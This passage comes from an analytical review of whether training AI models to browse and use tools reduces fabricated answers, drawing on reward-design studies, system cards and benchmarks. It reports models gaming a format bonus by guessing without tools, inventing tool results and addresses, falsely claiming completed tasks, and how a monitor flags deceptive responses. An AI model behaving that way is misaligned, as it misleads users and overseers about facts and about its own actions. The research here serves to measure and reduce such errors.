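A penalty of 5 makes the model useless, but with the browser on, a penalty of 0.2 or 1 removes about two thirds of the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by only 3 points, because guesses after failed searches are so rarely right. With the browser off, the penalty of 0.2 makes no difference, because a guess from memory with a 20% chance of being right is still worth making. A developer who tested a model trained with the 0.2 penalty only with search on would see it abstain sensibly and might not realise that it still guesses without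 search.

Browsing training can also reduce fabrication without any penalty for wrong answers. If practice raised the share of successful searches from 70% to 90%, the model that always answers would be wrong 27% of the time instead of 41%. It would still guess when a search failed, and with the browser off it would still be wrong 80% of the time. An ordinary outcome reward should produce this result if it works as intended.

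The example depends heavily on the model recognising a failed search. If it could not, it would estimate the same 59% chance of being right for every answer. That is above the 50% threshold, so even with a penalty of 1 the model would answer every question and be wrong 41% of the time. The penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model must also detect when the pages do not support its answer.

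### Rewarding the search

An outcome reward indirectly encourages a model to search, since searching leads to more right answers. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works in two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. The study looked for sessions in which the model did not search at all, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. The smaller model did at least one of these things in 23.36% of its sessions. It answered 19.8% of questions correctly in those sessions and 52.0% in the others. Hard questions may themselves lead to repeated searches, so these flaws may not have caused all the extra errors.

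Wang and colleagues then divided the training into two stages. In the first, the model earned a point whenever the text it retrieved contained the correct answer, regardless of the answer it gave. The second stage rewarded the final answer. For the smaller model, this cut the share of flawed sessions to 6.96% and raised the share in which it retrieved the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%. More searches succeeded, but the training still did not penalize guessing after a failed search.

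The developers of Amazon's *Rufus-Air* at first added a small bonus to the reward for putting a final answer in the required format, even if the answer was wrong. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using its tools. The developers removed the bonus, and the requirement of two successful tool calls also guards against such guesses. They also dropped about a quarter of the candidate questions because the model had answered them correctly without tools in at least one of eight attempts.

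These measures discourage the model from skipping the search, but they cannot ensure that it uses what it finds. It could run two irrelevant searches, answer from memory, and still receive the full reward if the answer happened to be right. The developers acknowledge this and read sessions to look for such cases.

Another part of the reward still favours answering. A session that uses up its budget without a final answer scores −0.1, while a completely wrong answer scores 0. This probably discourages endless searching, but it also means that a model near its limit scores higher by guessing than by stopping without an answer.

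The final version of the reward did improve searching. During training, sessions with more than 45 tool calls became almost three times as common, and the share of those sessions that earned a reward of at least 0.9 rose from 24% to 43%. The model's score on BrowseComp rose from 34.2% to 37.2%, with a search service it had not used in training. The developers did not report how many of its failures were wrong answers and how many were abstentions, so the effect on fabrication is unknown.

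### Does honesty emerge by itself?

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the live web, with up to ten tool calls per question, and rewarded only the final answer and its format. They report that several behaviours emerged from this training, including honesty when the model cannot find an answer. If this effect were reliable, it would be strong evidence that browsing training makes models more careful without any reward for abstaining.

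Zheng and colleagues' evidence is a single example, one of four illustrating different behaviours, in which the model declines to answer because it has not found the answer. They do not report how often the model abstained before or after training. Qwen2.5-7B had already learned to follow instructions and may have declined to answer some questions from the start. They also note that the usual measures of accuracy give no credit for abstaining.

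Their reward also favoured guessing, slightly more than right-or-wrong scoring does, because it gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. If the reference answer were "Louis King", the wrong answer "Louis Malle" would earn half a point and "I don't know" would earn nothing. A model trained this way may still abstain sometimes, especially on questions where every attempt scores 0, but the reward doesn't encourage it to abstain more often.

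Measurements on the same base model also suggest that honesty does not emerge on its own. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia with an ordinary outcome reward. Afterwards, the model abstained on 1.2% of the test questions and answered 43.6% wrongly. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating example sessions, abstained on 1.7%.

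### Paying the model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests as a baseline for a reward that makes abstaining worthwhile. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention *r*, a value between the two. This is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right exceeds *r*.

The reward for abstaining, *r*, varied by question. It was higher for training questions that an earlier version of the model, trained without any reward for abstaining, usually got wrong. A setting called the courage factor controlled how strongly the reward favoured attempting an answer. At the paper's preferred setting, *r* was initially about 0.13 for a question that the earlier version had answered correctly half the time, and about 0.45 for one that it had never answered correctly. By the formula above,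 this favours abstaining on questions where the chance of success is below about 25%. During training, the system lowered *r* if the model abstained more than expected and raised it if the model abstained less.

The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. In every case the model could search and was first trained to imitate 5,000 sessions from a larger model.

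| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Outcome reward | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed abstention reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Fixed abstention reward of 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 75.0% |
| Adjusted abstention reward | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

The ordinary outcome reward reduced wrong answers by 3.4 points compared with imitation, mainly because the model answered more questions correctly. The adjusted abstention reward reduced them by a further 15.7 points but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The share of attempted questions that the model got right rose by 10.3 points. Both versions had the same search tool and starting model, so the change in reward probably caused the difference.

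The loss in accuracy is less certain than the fall in wrong answers. Two runs that gave no reward for abstaining should have been equivalent, but their accuracy differed by 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose their preferred courage factor after seeing the results of several, which may make it look slightly better than it is. Neither problem could account for a 15.7-point fall in wrong answers.

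The fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers as the adjusted one, but lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more. Adjusting the reward helped less at more cautious settings. With the courage factor that produced the most abstention, the model got 45.8% of questions right and 15.9% wrong, close to the results of a fixed reward of 0.6.

The fixed reward failed when the model had not first learned to search by imitation. Even with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model ended up abstaining on 99.9% of the questions and getting none right. According to the formula, a reward that small should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. But the formula describes the best strategy for a model that can already search, and this one was still learning. Early in training, most of its searches probably led to wrong answers, while abstaining earned a reward every time.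 Once it abstained on nearly every question, it had almost no successful searches to learn from. The adjusted reward avoided this collapse. From the same starting point, it produced 29.5% wrong answers and 45.9% accuracy, compared with 49.0% and 49.3% for an outcome reward.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods that change the training examples but not the reward. In one, they mixed unanswerable questions into the reinforcement learning, with erratic results. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, the model that had not first been trained by imitation abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while the model that had abstained on 1.8%.

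Adding refusals to the sessions that the model imitated worked better than the paper's discussion suggests. When 10% of the sessions ended in a refusal, the model abstained on 10.9% of the test questions. Its wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 36.6%, while its accuracy fell by only half a point. Schulman had argued that imitation can teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so. This model seems to have learned something about when to abstain, since nearly all the added abstentions replaced wrong answers. Search may make this easier, because a failed search leaves visible signs in the text, whereas a gap in the model's memory does not. Increasing the share of refusals to 30% did not make the model abstain more often, so developers cannot use this method to choose how cautious the model should be.

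These experiments used one small model, a fixed copy of Wikipedia and questions with short answers. The abstention reward does not require a browser, and developers can also penalise wrong answers when training a model to answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues tested the model only with search available, so it could have learned to abstain when the retrieved passages do not contain the answer, without getting better at recognising what it does not know.

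## Whether the effect survives when the browser is removed

Without a browser, a model can't use a failed search as a sign that it lacks the answer. It has to distinguish between names or dates it remembers and ones it is guessing. Browsing training gives it little practice at this, because developers often remove questions the model can answer from memory, and it can use the search tool for the rest.

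Some transfer is still plausible. When an agent searches for its own guess and finds pages that contradict it, it scores better if it drops the guess, so it could learn to rely less on uncertain recall. An agent that learns when searching is worthwhile must also learn something about which questions it cannot answer without it. But an agent could equally learn to guess freely because it can use later pages to correct its guesses, and it would then keep guessing without the browser, when it could no longer check them.

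### OpenAI's models on questions about people

OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, runs on an early version of the reasoning model o3 that the company trained on browsing tasks with reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested it on PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people. Deep research answered 86% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 13%, while o1, an earlier reasoning model, answered 55% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 20%.

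OpenAI does not state whether deep research could browse during this test, but it almost certainly could, since the company describes the model's heavy reliance on online search as a protection against these errors. The result therefore bears only on the claim about hallucination with the browser on. The true error rate was somewhat below 13%, because some answers that the grader marked false were more up to date than the answer key. When asked about a well-known person's children, for example, deep research sometimes correctly named more children than the key listed.

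Two months later, OpenAI (2025) reported PersonQA results for the finished o3 and the smaller o4-mini in their system card. Both models can search the web while reasoning. o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1.

OpenAI again does not say whether the browser was on, but this time it was probably off. In the same card, o3's accuracy on SimpleQA is 49%, close to the 54% that OpenAI later published for o3 under the label "no web", whereas models with search get 90% or more. On PersonQA, o3 was also 27 points less accurate than deep research, a closely related model.

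The table includes an estimate of how often each model abstained, calculated by subtracting both published rates from 100%. This assumes that the rates are shares of all questions, as they are in OpenAI's SimpleQA results.

| Model | Published | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| o3-mini | February | 22% | 15% | 63% | 19% |
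| o1 | February | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| deep research | February | 86% | 13% | 1% | 93% |
| o1 | April | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | April | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | April | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The two cards give different figures for o1. OpenAI notes in the April card that its figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch, so it may have tested a newer o1. The test itself may also have changed. Comparisons between models are therefore safer within one card than across the two. But o1's error rate changed by only 4 points between cards, while o3's was 17 points higher than o1's within the same card, so such changes are unlikely to explain the gap between the two models.

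Deep research had the lowest error rate in the table because it found so many of the answers, an advantage it would lose with the browser off. When it failed to find the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, though the outdated answer key exaggerates this. o3-mini knew few of the answers, but had almost the same error rate because it declined most of the questions.

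o3 attempted about 92% of the questions and o1 about 63%. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. OpenAI's own description is similar: o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. The company adds that it does not know why and that more research is needed.

OpenAI considers o4-mini's high hallucination rate unsurprising, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. OpenAI's February figures don't fit this explanation well, since o3-mini, also a small model, was less accurate than o4-mini but gave less than a third as many wrong answers. A model can abstain when it doesn't know the answer, so o4-mini's errors must partly reflect a greater readiness to answer than o3-mini's.

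These results count against the idea that browsing training reliably makes a model less likely to guess when it answers from memory. If it did, and nothing else had changed, o3 should have abstained more often than o1. But the results don't show that browsing training made o3 more likely to guess, because OpenAI also trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. If the rewards in that training gave no credit for abstaining, that alone could have taught o3 to guess.

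### Choosing "unknown" when the text gives no answer

The deep research card includes one test in which a browser should not help, a social bias test called BBQ. Its ambiguous questions describe a situation with two people and ask which of them fits some description, but leave out the information needed to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". OpenAI found that deep research chose this answer 63% of the time, compared with 96% for o1 and 97% for GPT-4o.

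This score alone does not establish that browsing training makes a model unwilling to admit ignorance. Practising on questions whose answers are always somewhere on the web might lead a model to expect that every question has an answer. But o1-preview, the early release of o1, also scored 63%, and OpenAI reports 94% for the finished o3 in the April card.

Both low scores therefore belong to early versions of models whose finished versions scored above 90%. OpenAI's changes between o1-preview and o1 raised the score by 33 points, and its changes between the early o3 behind deep research and the released o3 may have had a similar effect. The released o3 can also browse, so a model that browses can evidently still recognise an unanswerable question.

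Abstaining on BBQ takes a narrower skill than abstaining on PersonQA. BBQ's ambiguous questions supply a short text and offer "unknown" as a choice, so a model only has to detect that the text lacks the answer. o3 did this almost perfectly, yet it abstained on only about 8% of PersonQA, where it had to detect that its own memory lacked the answer. This fits the earlier finding that models can learn to abstain when retrieved passages lack the answer, and suggests that such learning does not necessarily carry over to questions without passages.

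### GPT-5 and o3 on long answers

The GPT-5 results from August 2025 are the most favourable evidence for the browser-off claim, because OpenAI tested the same models with and without the browser. gpt-5-thinking succeeds o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model, succeeds GPT-4o. The tests used LongFact's two question sets, one on broad concepts and one on specific objects, and FActScore's requests for biographies. The table gives the percentage of factual claims that contained errors, taken from OpenAI's separate charts for the browser-off and browser-on runs. The browser-on chart omits gpt-5-main and GPT-4o.

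| Model | Concepts, off | Objects, off | Biographies, off | Concepts, on | Objects, on | Biographies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
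| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | – | – | – |

o3's error rate was 5.4 to 6.5 times that of gpt-5-thinking with the browser off, and 5.7 to 6.4 times with it on. On all three sets of questions, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with web access. Better searching alone could not produce this pattern, because its benefit would disappear without the browser.

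The browser-off gain cannot be credited to browsing training because it has a more direct possible cause. OpenAI worked on the browser-on and browser-off settings separately, since many developers use its models without browsing tools. It also focused on complex, open-ended factual questions, the type that LongFact and FActScore contain. The results do fit the idea that browsing training made the model more careful in general, but they fit this separate work too.

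Using o3 as the predecessor also makes the gain look larger than it is. With the browser off, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before answering, had error rates of 0.9% and 1.1% on the two LongFact sets and 5.6% on biographies. It was about as reliable as gpt-5-thinking on LongFact and only somewhat worse on biographies. o3 made false claims four to seven times as often as GPT-4o, so much of the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reversed an increase in errors that o3 had introduced. gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, did no better than GPT-4o on the two LongFact sets and slightly worse on biographies.

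Without web pages to read, GPT-4o made few errors, o3 made many, and gpt-5-thinking made few again, while OpenAI's models became steadily better at using the web. If browsing training by itself had a strong effect on answers from memory, something else must have hidden that effect in o3.

The number of claims a model makes can also affect its error rate. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims than o1 on PersonQA. If o3 also wrote longer or more detailed biographies than gpt-5-thinking, it would have included more obscure facts, where errors are more common. A model can have a lower claim-level error rate because it leaves out doubtful details, which helps readers but does not require the model to know more.

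For o3, access to pages cut the error rate by about three quarters on biographies but only about a quarter on concepts. With the browser on, o4-mini did slightly worse on concepts. Biographies depend on dates, places and names that a page can supply, while models have seen the material needed for a general explanation of a concept many times in training.

The gap between the two models nearly disappeared on short questions. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA wrongly and o3 46%. A model writing a biography can leave out a birth date it is unsure of, but if a SimpleQA question is about that date, the model must either abstain or guess. gpt-5-thinking had learned to write long answers with few false claims, but it still guessed often when a question required a fact it didn't have.

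### The models of 2026

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so its results for OpenAI's newer models are relevant to whether the effect survives without a browser. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Its main competitors had lower hallucination rates, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

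GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly. Of those 43, it answered about 37 wrongly and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only about 6. It scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on the test's overall index, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Its tendency to guess fell only modestly.

For the next two models at their highest reasoning effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so its lower rate did not come from declining questions it could have answered correctly. If Sol had the same accuracy as GPT-5.5, it would have given about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Astra about 20.

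OpenAI trains all these models to use web search. If that training were enough to make a model abstain when it has neither a page nor a memory to draw on, rates of 86% and 92% would be very hard to explain. The later fall to 51%, a drop of 41 points in one generation, looks more like the result of a change in how OpenAI rewards guessing, or in some other part of training, than the gradual effect of more browsing practice. It could in principle be a delayed benefit of better browsing training, but Sol could already browse well and had a higher rate than GPT-5.5.

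The test does not allow web search, which many users have, so the 86% figure should not be taken as the error rate of a ChatGPT conversation. The test is still relevant here because the browser-off claim is about what happens without search. The grading also gives no credit for doubt expressed alongside an answer, even though a wrong answer with a clear warning would serve a user better than the same answer stated with confidence. But the same grading applies to every model, so it could explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 only if GPT-5.5 added such warnings much more often.

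A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On the September results page for the original test by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question it could not answer. GPT-6 Astra, at its "high" setting, had the highest score, 44, on the index that weighs right answers against wrong ones.

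A model can have high accuracy and a low hallucination rate without a browser. On version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model got about 59% of the questions right and less than 5% wrong. These results are not comparable with the earlier ones for OpenAI's models.

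OpenAI's recent tests cannot settle whether the effect survives without a browser, because they no longer separate browsing from non-browsing as clearly as the GPT-5 card did. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, most of all at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI does not state whether the models could browse.

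The choice of conversations could also favour the newer model, because they are cases in which earlier models went wrong. A model with different weaknesses would tend to look better on them even if it made just as many errors elsewhere. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, part of Astra's advantage comes from how the conversations were chosen. The large drop on AA-Omniscience makes it likely that Astra did improve, but does not show why. OpenAI describes changes to Astra's alignment training, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, but does not link the fall in hallucination to browsing.

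### Open search agents without their tools

Open models allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train one copy of a model to search and then test it against the original with search switched off. There appears to be no published test of this kind that counts fabrications. *LiveBrowseComp* tested finished search agents without their tools, but it scored only accuracy, told the models to guess, and included no versions from before the browsing training. Several other studies come close to this test in different ways.

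*AdaSearch* (2025) examined the released version of Search-R1, the Qwen2.5-7B model that Jin and colleagues trained to search Wikipedia. The model searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory, so it scored 0 on a measure of how well a model recognises that its memory is sufficient. A copy trained by reinforcement learning without search scored higher on this measure and lower on accuracy. Its higher score is no sign of better judgement, because it had no search tool and had to answer every question from memory, which was bound to be enough for some of them.

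A model that always searches never has to decide whether it knows something. Search-R1's training rewarded only outcomes and did not penalize unnecessary searches, so the model had no reason to make that decision. Without the browser, it would have to judge what it knows, which its training had not required.

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to simulate searches without a search engine. The model writes a query, writes the search results from memory, reasons about them and gives an answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for a wrong answer in that format, with nothing extra for abstaining. The researchers tested the models on six sets of questions and counted exact matches. The table shows the averages for the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

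| Training | Search during the test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None, told to reason step by step | None | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | None | 38.6% |
| Self-written searches | None | 43.1% |
| Search-R1, trained on Wikipedia | Google | 37.1% |

A model that relied only on its own memory thus answered more questions correctly than one that could use Google. The advantage was smaller when Search-R1 was trained from the base version of Llama, which had no instruction training, and reached 40.4%. Search-R1 was also trained with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it may have performed worse with Google's results. The comparison lacks a test of Search-R1 without its search tool, which would have shown how much of its ability remained.

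Reinforcement learning without real or imitated searches produced about three quarters of the same improvement over the untrained model. Part of that gain may reflect the exact-match scoring, since training teaches the expected form of answer. Whatever the cause, accuracy from memory can rise by 14 points without any browsing practice. An increase in a search agent's browser-off accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that browsing practice helped, unless researchers compared the agent with a model that had practised the same questions without search.

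Fan, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method could reduce hallucination by helping the model make better use of what it knows. If the model attempted every question before and after training, the share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 57%. But they did not count abstentions, and the fall would be smaller if the untrained model declined some questions that the trained one answered wrongly. The method is also risky because, as long as the final answer is right, it rewards a model for writing passages that look like search results but come from no source, without checking whether they are true.

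Another result from the same paper helps explain why better recall need not lead to fewer fabrications. On the Bamboogle question set, Llama-3.1-8B produced a correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts for 87.2% of the questions, about two and a half times its success rate with a single attempt. Yet taking the most frequent answer from many attempts helped only slightly, across all the models tested. The correct answer was often among the model's answers, but wrong ones could recur just as consistently, so frequency did little to identify it. A search engine can provide a way to check which answer is correct. Without one, a model trained to produce more of the facts it recalls unreliably will give more right answers and may also give more wrong ones, as o3 did on PersonQA.

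They also tested the reverse transfer, from training without a browser to answering with one. When they replaced the results each model had written itself with up to three real ones, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 43.1% to 35.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training in one setting helps in the other therefore seems to depend on the model.

The most encouraging evidence comes from training that gives a correct answer slightly less reward if the model searched for it. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about pictures with image and text search. The training set mixed about 3,400 questions that required a search with 1,600 that did not. A question counted as search-free if an earlier trained version of the model answered it correctly without searching in at least one of eight attempts.

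After training, the model made about a third fewer searches than a version that had to search twice for every question, and its accuracy was 3 points higher. When Wu and colleagues removed either the search penalty or the balanced training set, the model soon used nearly all the searches it was allowed, much like Search-R1. Selective searching therefore came from the penalty and the balanced training set together, not from browsing training alone.

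Wu and colleagues also found that, on two of their test sets, the trained model answered more questions correctly without searching than the original model did. They interpret this as better use of internal knowledge. Training could also have stopped the model from searching for answers it could already give, which would raise the number of correct answers without a search even if its memory was no better.

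Wu and colleagues' model had to distinguish to some extent between questions it could answer alone and questions it could not. A model needs the same ability to answer carefully with the browser off. But Wu and colleagues left the search tools available throughout, so the model could search when it was uncertain. The reward gave it no incentive to abstain instead, because it treated an abstention and a wrong answer alike.

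## Fabricated actions, tool results and page contents

The errors counted so far are mostly false statements about the world. A model trained to use tools can also make false statements about its own session. It can report a search it never ran, invent what a tool returned, describe text that was not on the page, or claim to have finished an impossible task. These errors are hard to catch because the answer looks like an account of what the model did.

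In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model used in many of the search studies above, to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a particular tool. The model had no tools, but it replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When they asked it to fetch reviews of another restaurant, it said that it had no direct access to such a tool and suggested looking on Google or Yelp.

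Benchmarks rarely expose these errors if every tool works and every task is possible. Training can therefore raise a model's score on such a benchmark while making the errors more or less common, and there is evidence of both.

### Calling tools that do not exist

Yin and colleagues built two tests around 296 tools for purposes such as web search, transport, finance and health care. For each tool, they had ChatGPT-4o write two requests. In the no-tool test, the user names the tool but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the request requires a particular tool and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory. In both tests, the model should say that it lacks the necessary tool.

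Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses and counted a hallucination if the tested model called the missing tool, claimed to have it, tried to create it, or simply answered the question. This is broader than fabrication as defined here, because a model that tries the calculator on a weather question fails the distractor test even if it states nothing false.

Yin and colleagues studied the effect of training on hallucination by reproducing ReCall, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason and call tools. Each practice task came with a set of simulated tools and a question that the model could answer by calling the right ones, and the reward depended on the outcome. The researchers tested a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps. The score on the tool tasks rose steadily during training, and so did both hallucination rates.

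The table shows the results for the original model, two ways of training it, and two attempts to repair the version that hallucinated most.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
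| Reasoning version, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, trained to prefer honest responses | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The practice tasks help explain the rise. The available tools could always solve them, so the model never saw a task where the right response was to say that a tool was missing, and training never penalized it for always calling one.

The training lowered the model's scores on two instruction-following tests by less than 3 points each and raised its score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use from 13.6% to 23.5%. But it also made the model much worse at recognising when it lacked a tool. A developer who measured only task success would have seen an improvement and missed this problem.

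Yin and colleagues trained only on simulated tools, not on browsing, and left out the questions requiring search that the original ReCall also used. Extending their result to search agents is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for training like that of Jin and colleagues, which also supplied a search tool that always returned something and rewarded only the final answer.

### Is reasoning to blame?

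Both hallucination rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems that involve no tools, so the effect does not require practice with tools. They suspect that training a model to produce confident chains of reasoning teaches it to fill gaps with plausible content.

Their main evidence is the comparison between the two trained versions in the table. Both were trained with the same tasks, reward and settings, but only one had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool. The no-tool hallucination rate rose by 55 points in the version that had to write out its reasoning and by 7 points in the other.

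However, the version with reasoning also learned more. Its score on tool tasks rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version without reasoning. If hallucination increases as a model becomes more practised at calling tools, the version that learned less would have hallucinated less anyway. Comparing saved copies of the two versions at the same tool-task score would help separate these explanations.

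Models whose reasoning can be switched on and off provide a cleaner test, because the weights stay the same. For Qwen3-8B, switching reasoning on raised the distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8% but the no-tool rate only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. For Qwen3-32B, both rates rose by about 4 points. Reasoning seems to make these models more likely to act, but by itself it produced much smaller increases than the jump from 35% to 90%.

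Hallucination rates also vary greatly between models. DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated on 10.8% of the no-tool requests and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, on 17.6%. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, the rates were 1.0% for the standard version and 4.4% for the reasoning version. The reasoning version did worse in every pair that Yin and colleagues tested, so the direction of the effect looks general. The 90% rate does not look general, because it came from a small model trained on one narrow kind of task.

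Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. After the maths training, similarity stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which suggested that the training had disturbed how the model handled those requests. But after the tool training, which produced the 90% rate, activity changed by similar amounts for both kinds of task, and similarity fell only to about 0.87 in the early layers. The amount of internal change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will hallucinate.

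### Repairing the model afterwards

The simplest remedy, telling the model not to use any tool that the prompt did not provide, lowered the no-tool rate by less than 3 points.

The other was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. When a tool was missing, the better response stated this and the worse one contained a made-up tool and output. To keep the model from refusing everything, other pairs favoured a correct tool call over a needless refusal. This training cut the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%. It also lowered the tool-task score from 0.45 to 0.34.

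Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful. Two fixes tested on one small model are not enough to establish this, especially since both were applied after reinforcement learning had already increased hallucination. Neither fix included tasks with missing tools in the reinforcement learning, where the model could have learned when to call a tool and when to admit it had none. In the search experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning removed many wrong answers with little loss of accuracy.

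### Practising with broken tools

OpenAI included failures in the training of gpt-5-thinking. Its GPT-5 system card reports that o3 sometimes misstated what actions it had taken or falsely claimed to have completed tasks, and that earlier models invented information when a tool such as the browser was unreliable. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that required tools, disabled the tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for saying that it could not complete the task. It did the same with coding tasks made impossible by an obstacle such as no network access, and with requests from which it had removed something essential, such as the image a question was about.

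OpenAI calls the resulting errors deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Deception covers more than hallucination, but both terms apply when a model receives an error message and then describes a web page. The table compares the two models on OpenAI's tests.

| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
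| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The models differ in many ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version of gpt-5-thinking without this training. Still, the pattern of gains suggests that the training was an important cause. The gains are very large on the first three tests, which recreate situations the model had practised, but only 9 points on AbstentionBench, whose questions are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a false premise or a missing detail. A general improvement in the newer model would probably have produced more even gains.

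The same pattern suggests that the model learned something fairly narrow. It learned to report visible signs that something was missing, such as an error code or an absent image, but on SimpleQA without web access it still gave almost as many wrong answers as o3.

The benefit extended to ordinary use to some extent. OpenAI ran an automated monitor on the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. In an internal test, 81% of the flagged responses were deceptive, and the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If deception was more common in that test than in real conversations, a larger share of the flags in real use would be false alarms, so the comparison between the models is more informative than either rate. The flagged responses included several kinds of deception,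 some of them minor, not just invented tool results.

These results suggest that tool use does not by itself cause models to invent tool results. Yin and colleagues trained their model only on tasks that its tools could solve, and it became much more likely to invent tools. OpenAI's model also trained on tasks that it could not complete and was rewarded for saying so. It rarely invented results when its browser failed.

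### Agents that click and fill in forms

Navigation training usually resembles Yin and colleagues' practice tasks more than OpenAI's. Developers want examples of success, so they discard tasks that look impossible and failed sessions.

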